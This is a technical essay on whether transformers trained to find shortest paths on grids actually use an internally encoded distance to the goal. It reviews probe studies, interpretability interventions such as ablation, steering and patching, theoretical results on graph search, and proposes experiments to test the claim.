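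A simpler test, which needs no probe, could give the model the question and the first 15 correct moves of a 35-move path, then let it finish. The model would also get a new question that starts from the node reached after those 15 moves. Both tasks have the same goal and 20 moves left, so a rule that depends only on remaining distance should do equally well on both. If the model does worse when it continues the longer path, then the late position, the earlier moves or the original start node must be affecting it.

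### Adding slightly longer paths

A little extra training fixes much of the failure. Tong and colleagues added longer paths to the training data, then tested questions whose shortest paths were 30 moves. Adding paths of 32 or 34 moves, as about 1% of the data, raised success to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 moves helped much less, even when they made up 12% of the data, and paths of 80 moves made performance worse.

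The small number of examples needed suggests that the model extends an existing skill rather than learning a new one for longer paths. But the need for any examples from each new range suggests that the original skill was not a general rule of moving closer to the goal, since such a rule would work without them.

The harm done by 80-move paths is harder to reconcile with a rule based only on remaining distance. These paths pass through every remaining distance from 80 down to 1, so they include practice at 21 to 30 moves from the goal and at late positions, but their total length is not near 30. The model may therefore depend on the total length of the path, perhaps because it plans the route at the start or counts down from an initial estimate. Paths this long are also unusual in other ways. The greatest possible grid distance on a 50-by-40 map is 88, so a shortest path of 80 moves either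 runs nearly from corner to corner or includes a large detour.

Two versions of the added training could separate practice at long distances from practice at late positions. Both would use paths of 32 moves. The first would compute the loss only on the first 12 moves, so the model would practise with 21 to 32 moves left, but only at early positions. The second would compute it only on the last 12, so the model would practise at late positions with at most 12 moves left. The original model's problem was long distances if the first version is enough to restore success at 30 moves, and late positions if the second is.

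## From a distance estimate to a rule for choosing moves

The map model writes compass letters, not distances, so an estimate of the remaining distance can explain its success only if the model uses that estimate to choose a move. The third step of Tong and colleagues' argument is that a model with this estimate can apply a heuristic such as "move towards the goal". To do so, the model needs more than the remaining distance, which is the only quantity their probe predicted.

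### Heuristics in search algorithms

In computer science, a heuristic is a function h that estimates each node's distance to the goal. Search algorithms use it to decide which node to examine next. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of nodes it has found but not yet examined, and takes the one with the smallest h. The A* algorithm also counts the moves from the start to each node, g, and takes the node with the smallest g + h. If h never exceeds the true distance, A* finds a shortest path. Grid distance meets this condition because walls never shorten a path.

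Both algorithms can drop a route that turns out badly and go back to an earlier node on the list. The map model can't do this in its answer, where every move it writes adds to the length of the path. It might search inside its layers before it writes a move, but the heuristic that Tong and colleagues describe is a simpler rule that looks one step ahead. Write d(v) for the distance from node v to the goal. The step rule is

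next node = the open neighbour v with the smallest d(v)

A distance-based heuristic, in the sense that matters here, is an estimate of d together with this comparison.

If d is the exact remaining distance, the step rule follows a shortest path to the goal, so the only difficulty is computing d. For example, a node seven moves from the goal always has a neighbour six moves away, namely the next node on a shortest path, so the rule reaches the goal in exactly seven moves.

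If d is the grid distance, the rule can get stuck. On the walled map from the first section, it starts at S, moves east to (1,0) and meets the wall. The three open neighbours all have a grid distance of 3. Suppose that it goes north, to (1,1), where the wall again blocks the way east:

| Open neighbour of (1,1) | Grid distance to G | Remaining distance to G |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2), to the north | 4 | 4 |
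| (0,1), to the west | 4 | 6 |
| (1,0), to the south | 2 | 6 |

The best move is north, around the wall, when the rule uses remaining distance. If it uses grid distance instead, it chooses south, straight back to (1,0), and never gets past the wall.

Forbidding the rule to undo its last move changes this. Its options at (1,1) are then north and west, which tie. North leads around the wall and to the goal in seven moves, the shortest possible. If it breaks ties at random, the rule solves this question half the time without any estimate of the remaining distance. With longer walls, it would need several lucky choices in a row. A model that represents only the displacement and which edges are open next to its position could therefore solve some questions that require a detour.

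### Equal distances, opposite moves

A rule that chooses moves using only the remaining distance has to choose the same move for every node at that distance. On an open grid, a node six columns due west of the goal and a node six columns due east of it both have a remaining distance of 6, and a perfect probe would put both in the 5–6 class. But the shortest path starts with a move east from the first node and a move west from the second. In total, 24 nodes lie six moves from the goal, and a move east brings only 11 of them closer.

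The same distinction exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. According to *Dynamic programming* (2019), a set of study notes on the subject, the values of states are enough to choose actions if the agent has a model of its environment, because it can look one step ahead. Without such a model, estimating the value of each action is more useful. On the map, the remaining distance corresponds to a state's value, and information about which edges are open to the model.

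The transformer has learned the edges, so it could look ahead. Before each move, it would have to identify the neighbours it can reach, estimate the distance from each to the goal, and find the compass letter that leads to the one with the shortest estimate. Or its hidden states might represent a direction, such as the displacement or an arrow whose length is the remaining distance, and it could use that direction to choose a letter.

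The two-move classes are fine enough to rank neighbours on a four-direction grid, even though they are too coarse to follow a countdown. The remaining distances of adjacent nodes differ by at most one, and they can't be equal, because any route between adjacent nodes has an odd number of moves. Each open neighbour is therefore exactly one move nearer to the goal than the current node or one move farther away. The distances of a good neighbour and a bad one differ by two, which always puts them one class apart. From a node at distance 7, the neighbours are at 6 or 8, which fall in classes 3 and 4. From a node at distance 8, they are at 7 or 9, in classes 4 and 5.

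But Tong and colleagues' probe predicted one class per path, for the current state. A more direct experiment would train four probes, one for each direction, to predict whether a move that way shortens the remaining distance. The labels should mark every move that does, including those the model does not write. The last layers must carry information about the letter the model is about to write, however it chose that letter, so a probe for that letter alone would not show how the model chooses. At the start of the walled example, north, south and east all shorten the distance. A model that compares neighbours would have information about all three, while a model that follows a single planned route needs only one.

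### How accurate each move has to be

If the model got each move right 86.3% of the time, matching the probe's best accuracy, it would complete about 5% of 20-move paths (0.863^20). The model actually solves over 90% of the questions on new maps. To complete 90% of 13-move paths, which are close to the average length in training, it would need about 99.2% accuracy per move.

| Accuracy per move | Success over 13 moves | Success over 20 moves | Length with a 50% chance of success |
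|---|---|---|---|
| 86.3% | 15% | 5% | 5 moves |
| 95% | 51% | 36% | 14 moves |
| 99.2% | 90% | 85% | 86 moves |
| 99.8% | 97% | 96% | 346 moves |

The last column follows from a general relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studies how long a task language models can carry out. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model can't correct itself, it reaches a success rate s at length

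H = ln s / ln p

When a model's accuracy per step is already close to perfect, a small gain greatly increases the length of task it can complete. The paper also finds that the accuracy of real language models varies over long tasks, and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

The model cannot correct a wrong move on the map, at least under the success rate that Tong and colleagues use. A wrong move takes the model one step farther from the goal, so the finished path is at least two moves too long. The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. If all the errors fell on the same paths, 13.7% of paths would fail and 86.3% would succeed.

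Even that is less than 90%, so we can draw a conclusion without assuming independence. If every path that the probe misclassified also contained a wrong move, the success rate could not exceed the probe's accuracy of 86.29%. A model that solves 90% of paths must therefore solve more than a quarter of those the probe gets wrong. This argument assumes that the two figures come from the same model and map, which Tong and colleagues do not state. Either the probe understates how much the model knows about distance, or the model chooses its moves using something else.

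The first possibility is quite plausible, because the step rule needs only the order of the neighbours. If the model's estimates were two moves too high for every neighbour, a probe would put all of them in the wrong class, but the choice of move would be the same. Random errors are also less likely to change the ranking than the class. Suppose the errors in the model's estimates are normally distributed. A probe that reads these estimates would be right 86.3% of the time if the standard deviation were about 0.46 moves, since every distance lies half a move from the edge of its class. The distances of a good neighbour and a bad one differ by two moves, so with independent errors of this size the model would rank them wrongly about once in 1,000 comparisons. If it had to reject two bad neighbours at each node, it would still complete about 97% of 13-move paths.

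If this explanation is right, nearly all of the probe's errors should be off by a single class, which could be tested on the released checkpoints. If the probe often mistook a path of 5 moves for one of 15, small errors in a shared estimate could not explain it.

There is also good evidence that models can choose correct moves without a distance. Baumgartner and colleagues asked a transformer trained on random walks to complete loops. The shortest loops go to a neighbouring node and back. For these, several attention heads in the first layer attend to the node before last, which is where the walk has to return. This amounts to the rule "reverse the last move", which involves no distance. The model completed every such loop even with the past direction words erased from layer 2 onwards. Their shortest-path models do rely on the direction words, which suggests that these models work out their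 position by adding up moves as they go. Comparing that position with the goal's gives a displacement and so a direction, which the model could combine with stored information about nearby walls.

### Other uses for a distance signal

A model could also encode the remaining distance for some purpose other than choosing directions. Each answer on the map ends with the name of the goal and an end marker, and the model has to write them at the right moment. Either a count of the moves left or a comparison of the current node with the goal would be enough to determine when, but a count might be easier to maintain.

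Language models carry this kind of information without any map. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that linear probes can predict from a model's hidden states how many tokens the model has left to write. On grade-school mathematics problems, a probe on Qwen3-32B had an average error of 32.8 tokens during the answer, compared with 85.8 for a constant guess at the median. At the end of the prompt, a probe for the answer's full length had an error of 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for the constant guess. A stricter baseline in the paper takes the estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. Where a probe beats this countdown, the model must be revising its estimate as it writes.

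On the map, the number of remaining tokens is almost the same as the remaining distance. Just before the first move of a correct answer, it is the distance plus two, for the goal's name and the end marker. A probe trained on one can therefore predict the other. The length of the answer may also be a by-product of a route the model has already planned. The language models' estimates are linear, but Tong and colleagues found no linear probe that worked well on the map model. If the map model had a general-purpose signal of the same form for remaining length, a linear probe should have found it, so this result counts slightly against that explanation.

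The probe's accuracy for each distance class might help distinguish a signal for stopping from one for ranking neighbours. A stopping signal has to be accurate only in the last few moves, while a ranking signal has to distinguish distances of 14 and 16 as reliably as 2 and 4.

### A model that ranks its next steps

To show that a model follows a step rule, researchers have to find which candidates it compares and how it selects among them. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) did much of this for two-layer transformers trained to write shortest paths on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, with a marker after each, followed by the start and the target, and the model answers with the nodes along the path. The model was right 99.42% of the time on graphs absent from training. Single-layer models could not learn the task.

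Tong and colleagues cite this paper to show that transformers can learn shortest paths. They describe their own work as separate from research into which heuristics a model uses.

After the first layer, the hidden state at each marker represents the edge before it, and edges that are close together in the graph have similar hidden states. Cohen and colleagues compared these states with a standard way of laying out a graph in space. They built the line graph, in which each edge becomes a point and two points are linked if their edges share a node. They then computed the eigenvectors of its normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from these links. Each eigenvector assigns one coordinate to every edge. In the model with four attention heads, distances between edges in the hidden states had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in this layout.

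The second layer combines information about the candidates and the target. One head attends mainly to the edges at the current node, and another to the edges at the target. In the four-head model, with attention scaled so that the strongest in each example is 1, the first of these heads averaged 0.75 on edges at the current node and 0.03 on other edges. The second averaged 0.87 on edges at the target and 0.04 on other edges. The first head also attends less to the edge the path has just used, which would help the model avoid turning back.

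From these findings Cohen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that runs without the network, Spectral Line Navigation. It measures the distance in the layout from every edge at the current node to every edge at the target, follows the edge with the smallest distance, and repeats. Take a corridor of four nodes, 0–1–2–3, with the path at node 1 and the target at node 3. The first useful eigenvector gives the three edges these coordinates:

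| Edge | Coordinate | Distance to edge 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2–3 | −0.71 | 0 |

Two edges meet at node 1. Edge 1–2 is closer to the target's edge, so the algorithm moves to node 2. This applies the step rule to edges instead of neighbouring nodes.

The algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases. That figure is somewhat generous, because the first eigenvector was enough for only roughly 80% of graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the rest. Since the model and the algorithm are both nearly always right, they would agree on most questions even if they worked in different ways.

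The model's mistakes are more informative because they were most common where other routes were only slightly longer than the shortest, so a small error in distance could reverse a ranking. Cohen and colleagues also predicted when training would fail. A graph of 10 nodes can have 45 edges, and they reasoned that a hidden state with fewer than 45 components couldn't represent the whole layout. Models with 64 components learned the task. Those with 32 failed, although they could learn graphs of up to 25 edges, but not of up to 35. This fits their account, but a smaller network also has less capacity for any other method, and the layout that best matched the four-head model's hidden states used only four eigenvectors.

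Tong and colleagues' probe result is comparable to only one part of this evidence, the finding that hidden states reflect distance. Even there, Tong and colleagues probed for the distance from a single node, whereas Cohen and colleagues found distances between the possible next steps and the target. The probe result does not show which information the model combines when it chooses a move, nor does it provide an explicit rule whose paths a researcher could compare with the model's.

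*Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) made that comparison earlier, in a setting closer to the map experiment. It examines a one-layer transformer that finds paths in a graph, though not necessarily the shortest. The model attends to just two tokens, the current node and the goal, so its information about the edges must be in its weights. The paper reduces the model to a short algorithm that forms one vector from these two tokens and moves to the node whose embedding has the highest inner product with it. On 2,000 new pairs of nodes, over 75% of the algorithm's paths were identical to the model's. Many graphs have several valid paths between two nodes, so matching the model's path is a harder test than finding a valid one. The algorithm scores every possible next node but never computes how far the current node is from the goal, the one quantity that Tong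 and colleagues probed.

### What theory proves about looking ahead

Whether a transformer can compare distances to the goal before each move is also a mathematical question. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) comes close to answering it, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean. The paper studies depth-first search on directed graphs, which have one-way edges. The search moves to an unvisited node whenever it can and otherwise steps back along its path. The prompt lists the edges, and the network writes every move of the search, including the steps back.

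They add a look-ahead of L moves. Before each move, the network checks which unvisited next nodes are at most L−1 moves from the target. If there are any, it goes to the first of them in a fixed order. If there are none, it continues with ordinary depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k from 3 upwards, some transformer with k layers does this with

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

With eight layers, the depth of the map model, the construction has a look-ahead of 33 moves. It stores with each edge the set of nodes its endpoints can reach within a certain number of moves, and each middle layer doubles that number. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that trained transformers do something similar, because attention in its models seemed to merge such sets from layer to layer.

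A probe could estimate the distance to the goal from sets of reachable nodes. If the sets show whether the goal is within 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 moves, they narrow the distance to a range such as 9–16. With the mix of path lengths estimated earlier, a probe that had only this range and always chose its most common class would be right about 45% of the time. The map probe's 86% accuracy would require finer information, which might be the remaining distance or just the grid distance.

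The look-ahead accepts or rejects each candidate without comparing it with the others. Ma and Sojoudi give the example of a node u that has one edge to the target and another to a node v, which also leads to the target. With a look-ahead of 2, both candidates qualify. If v comes first in the fixed order, the search takes two moves when one would be enough. This would happen constantly on a grid. From a node six moves from the goal, the neighbours are five or seven moves away, and a look-ahead of 33 accepts them all. It would accept only the closer neighbours if the limit were five or six. This suggests that the current node's distance could help to choose a move after all, by setting the limit, but in the construction the limit depends only on the number of layers.

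Ma and Sojoudi define the stronger policy separately. Among the unvisited next nodes that qualify, it picks the one with the shortest remaining route through unvisited nodes. They prove that this policy takes a shortest path to any target within L moves. For more distant targets they calculate its worst-case efficiency, the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves the search makes. If the start can reach n nodes, and n is at least L+2, this is

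efficiency = (L + 1)/(2n − L − 3)

With a look-ahead of 33 and the 2,000 nodes in Tong and colleagues' training map, the worst case is below 1%. It occurs when the search first explores a long dead end and has to come all the way back.

These results are about the policy, whichever system carries it out. Ma and Sojoudi's corollary on depth and efficiency assumes that a transformer implements the policy. They do not prove that one can, and they state that they do not claim their own construction meets this assumption.

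Ma and Sojoudi's theorem about training is narrower still. It covers a two-layer network, with its first layer fixed in advance, that learns ordinary depth-first search without look-ahead from specially designed examples. They note that large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics, and expect a theory of this to need tools for estimating values such as the distance to a goal.

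## Whether models use the distance that probes find

Proofs like Ma and Sojoudi's establish only what a transformer can compute. Finding out whether the trained map model uses the distance in its hidden states requires changing that distance and checking whether the model's moves change too. Tong and colleagues did not run this test. Other researchers have run similar tests on models that move around grids, but readers can easily conclude too much or too little from the results.

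### Information that a model does not use

A hypothetical hidden state has only two components, the remaining distance and the horizontal part of the displacement. At S on the walled map from the first section, it is (7, +3). If the next layer writes E whenever the second component is positive, the distance has no effect on the move, even though a probe could read it perfectly. The model would still write E if the 7 were changed to a 2.

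*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that, in general, later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. In the case of distance, a layer may have computed it for another purpose, such as ending the answer at the right moment, or attention may have copied it along with something useful. Training does little to remove unused information, because it only adjusts the network to predict the next token better.

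If Tong and colleagues probed the map model at the colon, and their layer 7 is the last layer, then the distance the probe finds there can't affect any move, because that hidden state is used only to predict the name of the start node.

A low probe score doesn't rule out that a model uses the distance either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states of the tokens that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but replacing their hidden states no longer changed the answer.

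### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose that a linear probe has found a direction in the hidden state along which the distance increases. Write u for a vector of length 1 in that direction and u·h for the size of the hidden state's component along it. A researcher can then change the hidden state in three ways while the network runs:

ablation: h′ = h − (u·h)u

steering: h′ = h + αu

patching: h′ = h + (u·h* − u·h)u

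Ablation removes the component along u, and steering adds a chosen amount α to it. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives both formulas. Patching replaces the component with its value in h*, the hidden state from another input. More often, researchers patch the entire hidden state, so h′ equals h*.

In the two-component example, u is (1, 0). Ablation turns (7, +3) into (0, +3), steering with α = −4 turns it into (3, +3), and patching from a question with five moves left turns it into (5, +3). The model writes E each time, which correctly indicates that it doesn't use the distance. Patching the entire hidden state from a question whose goal lies three columns west would change the move to W, but only because the patch changes the displacement.

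This combination of probes and interventions became well known through work on the board game Othello. According to Arghal and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained to predict Othello moves developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a study that applied the same two steps to the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Researchers could use probes to decode the best move several turns ahead, and patching showed that the network depended on this information in certain positions.

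Ablation is the simplest of the three. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the direction for a feature, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If the model uses the distance to get around walls on the map, removing it should mainly lower performance on questions with a detour. A similar drop on questions without a detour would suggest that the edit had damaged something else, such as the displacement.

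According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), an intervention should be complete, changing all the information about the property in question, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. An incomplete edit can leave a second copy of the information in place, so it may have no effect even when the model uses the property. An unselective edit can change the output even when the model does not use the property.

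The probe may also find a direction that the network doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines linear probes trained by ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights. These probes decoded their target, but changing the hidden state along their directions did not have the effect that changing the target should have. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network doesn't use correlates slightly with the target by chance, and the probe can exploit that correlation. The paper compares these probes with Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses a direction by its effect on the model's output rather than by how well it predicts the target.

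The effect of patching one direction also needs to be compared with the effect of patching the whole hidden state at the same place. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) patches one probed direction in robot navigation models, using its value from a mirrored version of the same event. When the target was out of view, this reproduced at most 6.9% of the effect that mirroring had on the model's turn at the main places tested, with an uncertainty range of 0.9% to 15%. Patching the whole hidden state at the same place reproduced 11.2%, so the single direction's small effect may still be more than half of what any patch there could achieve.

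None of these formulas applies directly to Tong and colleagues' probe, which is an MLP. It has no single direction u, because the change to a hidden state that raises the predicted distance depends on that hidden state. For example, a larger distance might correspond to a larger value of some component when the goal is in the east, but a smaller value when the goal is in the west.

### Goal distance in GPT-OSS-20B

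Arghal and colleagues looked for the distance to the goal in GPT-OSS-20B, which reads its map from the prompt. They gave it grids 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cells wide, ranging from fully open to mazes, and let it write some reasoning before each move. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on grids 7 cells wide to 78.7% on grids 15 cells wide, and from 100% on fully open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

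Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. But when a grid had a key and no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A rule that only compared distances to the goal would ignore the key.

To label the remaining distance, Arghal and colleagues used A* to find a shortest path from the agent to the goal. They then trained probes on hidden states from just before and just after the model's reasoning:

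| Probe | Stage | Average error (moves) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| MLP | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |

One suggestion is that reasoning about the grid helps the model represent distance more accurately. The average errors are consistent with this, but R² for the MLP probe fell. Since R² depends on squared errors, a few large mistakes can lower it even when the typical error shrinks. Only the linear probe improved on both average error and R².

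With average errors of about three moves, a step rule that compares neighbouring cells would work reliably only if the model's estimates were off by similar amounts for all of them. The probes can't show whether the errors were similar, because they predicted only the distance from the current cell. Arghal and colleagues also don't compare their probes with grid distance. If they trained the probes on grids of all sizes together, a probe could improve its predictions just by detecting that a grid is large, since paths on large grids tend to be longer.

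The probes for the grid's contents took a hidden state and the coordinates of one cell as input. Across grid sizes, the MLP probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. It found 83–99% of goals and 72–100% of agents, depending on grid size, but often mislabeled nearby cells as goals or agents too. It was worse at finding walls, which any estimate of remaining distance has to take into account. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward.

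Arghal and colleagues inferred a nonlinear code from the linear probe's much lower score, but the probe's design would produce a low score anyway. For a given hidden state, a linear classifier with two coordinates as extra inputs can only divide the grid into convex regions, at most one for each label it can give. It can't mark walls scattered among open cells, however the model encodes them. A linear probe with a separate output for every cell doesn't have this limitation. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a probe correctly classified 96.3% of cells on 5 by 5 grids as free, blocked or not yet seen, also from GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states.

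### Wrong moves on a decoded map

A suboptimal move could still be sensible if the model's internal map is wrong. To test this, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The share ranged from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls.

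This suggests that some errors come from an inaccurate map rather than from poor choices on an accurate one. Overall, however, the model's moves fit the real map better. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded one. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% on the largest grids and 87% on the smallest were right on the real one. The probe must therefore have missed information that the model used.

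Arghal and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about where the agent and the goal are. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions instead of one, the decoded maps explained more moves. Part of this increase is automatic, because more moves count as optimal when there are more candidate positions. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen nearby positions would show how much the decoded positions add.

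### Decoding a plan

The study also trained a small transformer to decode the model's next ten moves from three hidden states. This decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to work out later ones. With hidden states from before the model's reasoning, the best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time, against 0.1%. With hidden states from after reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but from the fifth move on, the states from before reasoning gave better predictions.

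A decoder this powerful might use information about the map to find a route itself. To test this, Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers. They reasoned that larger decoders should do better if the decoders were solving the navigation task, but the two-layer decoder did best overall. This is weak evidence against the possibility, because a larger decoder can also overfit on only 3,000 training runs.

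The decoder also estimated the length of the model's path. Its estimate was exactly right only 16% of the time before reasoning and 19% after, but the median error was one move. A hidden state that contains a rough plan therefore also contains a rough distance. The map experiment has the same ambiguity, because a probe's distance estimate might come from the number of moves in a planned route.

### Moving the agent or the goal

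Arghal and colleagues then tested whether patching could change GPT-OSS-20B's moves. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs where no move was optimal on both grids and the model moved correctly on each. They copied hidden states from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other at four sets of tokens: all the grid tokens, only those for the changed cells, those just before the reasoning, and those just after it.

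Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts at layers 7, 15 and 23, but patching all layers at once did. According to the appendix, patching all layers always worked, while the main text limits the effect to the grid tokens and the token immediately before the action. In 144 control cases where both grids required the same move, patching left the move unchanged.

The successful patches provide little information about distance. Replacing the hidden states of all the grid tokens at every layer amounts to giving the model the other grid. Replacing every layer's hidden state at the position just before the action comes close to copying the answer, because the model computes its next token from the final layer's state there. Moving the agent or the goal also changes the route and the direction of the goal, and may not change the distance. If the goal moves from three cells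 east of the agent to three cells west on an open grid, the distance is still 3.

The failed patches don't show that the model ignores distance either. When a researcher patches the grid tokens at layer 15, other tokens have already used the original grid in the first 14 layers. If the patch covers only the tokens before the reasoning, later tokens can still use the original grid. The experiment would have missed any use of distance that relied on several layers or tokens, so we can't tell from its results whether the model compares distances before every move, or at all.

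Information can also bypass a patch through the model's written reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Adding one sentence that said the second-choice move was correct switched the choice in every case where the first choice had a probability below 0.7. It did so in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

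Edits to hidden states near the end of the reasoning had much less effect. Steering towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the hidden states of up to 12 tokens redirected the model to the intended move in 20.8% of cases. These results do not test whether the model used the probed quantity, because the probe at this site predicted how settled the model's choice was, while the edits tried to change which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues caution that failed edits do not show that a model does not use the information.

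The map model allows a cleaner test because it writes no reasoning. Before its first move, its text contains only the question and the repeated start node. A patch at this point is the easiest to interpret, because information in the moves already written could bypass a later patch.

### Direction words in small grid models

Baumgartner and colleagues found a patch with a much clearer effect in their transformer trained on random walks. Each walk ended in a direction word, and the model had to name the next node. They took the first layer's output for that word from one walk and inserted it at the same position in a second walk with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model named the node that lay in the inserted direction from the second walk's current node. In 2.2%, it named the next node from the first walk.

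The first outcome is convincing because neither walk leads to that node on its own, so the patch can't have copied an answer. The inserted vector must have specified a direction to move in. Six of the layer's 12 attention heads could each produce this outcome at least 60% of the time with the others switched off. Ablating one head can therefore have little visible effect, because several others can do the same job.

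For the shortest-path models, the only evidence is the ablation showing that they depend on the direction words in the prompt. Those words describe the layout of the grid, so the models needed information about the map. The ablation doesn't show which quantities they computed from it, because setting a hidden state to zero removes everything it contains, including any displacement or distance. These models might use distance, but Baumgartner and colleagues decoded coordinates, not distance, so this hasn't been tested.

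### Moves that contradict the decoded distances

Luo and colleagues came closer to testing a step rule by decoding a distance for each possible move. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models on 5 by 5 grids. The agent saw only the four cells next to it, and the prompt listed the cells it had seen so far as free or blocked. A linear probe on the prompt's last token predicted the distance that would remain after a move up, right, down or left. Luo and colleagues calculated the correct distances as if unseen cells were open.

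The move with the shortest decoded distance was nearly always a best move, but the models often chose a different one. The table gives the percentage of states in which the probe's preferred move and the model's own move were right:

| Model | Both | Only the probe | Only the model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
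| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Another linear probe predicted the distance to the goal from every open cell. It was much more accurate than grid distance on cells where known walls force a detour. This comparison, which the map experiment lacked, makes it unlikely that these probes succeed simply by reading displacement.

The share of wrong moves may be somewhat inflated. According to the models' prompt, an unknown cell is not necessarily free, but the scoring treats it as free. A model that keeps to cells known to be free could therefore have cautious moves counted as wrong. Many runs also contained loops, in which the agent went back and forth between two cells. If the table counts every visit, it can include the same bad decision several times.

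Luo and colleagues then edited the hidden states to test whether the decoded distances affect the models' choices. Their first edit was the smallest change that raised the decoded distance for the model's own choice and lowered it for the probe's preferred move. At the greatest strength they tested, this edit should have shifted each distance by 8 moves, the largest grid distance on a 5 by 5 grid. The models' preferences barely changed. Larger edits along the probe's directions had an effect at some layers, but not consistently.

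They derived a second edit from pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. For each pair, they measured the change in the hidden state, Δh, and the change in the four decoded distances, Δr. They then fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ BΔr

The second edit was meant to make a move more attractive by adding Bδ to the hidden state, where δ is the desired change in distances. It shifted preferences more reliably than the first edit, especially in later layers. Shuffling the pairs of Δh and Δr to break the link between them removed this consistent effect. On 100 test grids, the second edit raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B.

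These gains don't prove that the models choose moves by distance. Blocking a cell changes the distances, but the hidden state may also record that there is now a wall to the north. The matrix B could include this information, and a model can avoid a wall without comparing distances. The procedure also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the probe's best valid move, so some of the improvement may have come from these corrections rather than the edit.

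The first edit may have failed because the models don't use the distances that the probe read, or because they use them through a different direction from the one the probe found, which is the problem that *Pretty Linear Liars* describes. In either case, a model can have good information about the distance after every move and still choose badly. This weakens Tong and colleagues' inference that a model uses a distance if it has one.

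The map model may well be different, because it was trained on shortest paths and any useful distance signal would have helped it in training. It also solves over 90% of questions on new maps, so its moves would rarely contradict an accurate probe. Agreement between its moves and the probe can't show that the model uses the distance to choose them, so an intervention matters more for this model than for the language models.

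### Changing the distance from 12 to 4

The decisive test for the map model would change the encoded distance and leave the displacement alone. Take a goal four columns east of the start, with walls that make the shortest path 12 moves long:

```
row  4    o---o---o---o---o
          |   |   |   |   |
row  3    o---o   o---o---o
          |   |   |   |   |
row  2    o---o   o---o---o
          |   |   |   |   |
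row  1    o---o   o---o---o
          |       |   |   |
row  0    S---o   o---o---G

column    0   1   2   3   4
```

The map continues as a mirror image below row 0. The shortest paths start with a move north or south, because the path east reaches a dead end after one move. The edit should make the hidden state indicate 4 moves instead of 12 while the displacement stays at (+4, 0). This displacement allows both distances, with detours of 0 and 8 moves, but no distance below 4.

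What happens next depends on how the model uses the distance:

| Use of the encoded distance | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|
| The model combines it with the displacement to tell whether the direct route is open | A different move: east, into the dead end |
| The model uses it to decide when to end the answer | An early stop: north or south as usual, then the goal's name after four moves |
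| The model compares the distances of neighbouring nodes | No change, unless the edit also alters those distances |
| The model does not use it | No change |

The first prediction follows because the only four-move path to a goal four columns east is E E E E. To make the model stop early, the researcher may have to edit the encoded distance at more than one token. One edit is enough if the model sets a countdown at the start, but a model that estimates the distance afresh at each move would correct itself at the next token. In that case, the researcher would have to set the encoded distance to 3 after the first move, 2 after the second, and so on.

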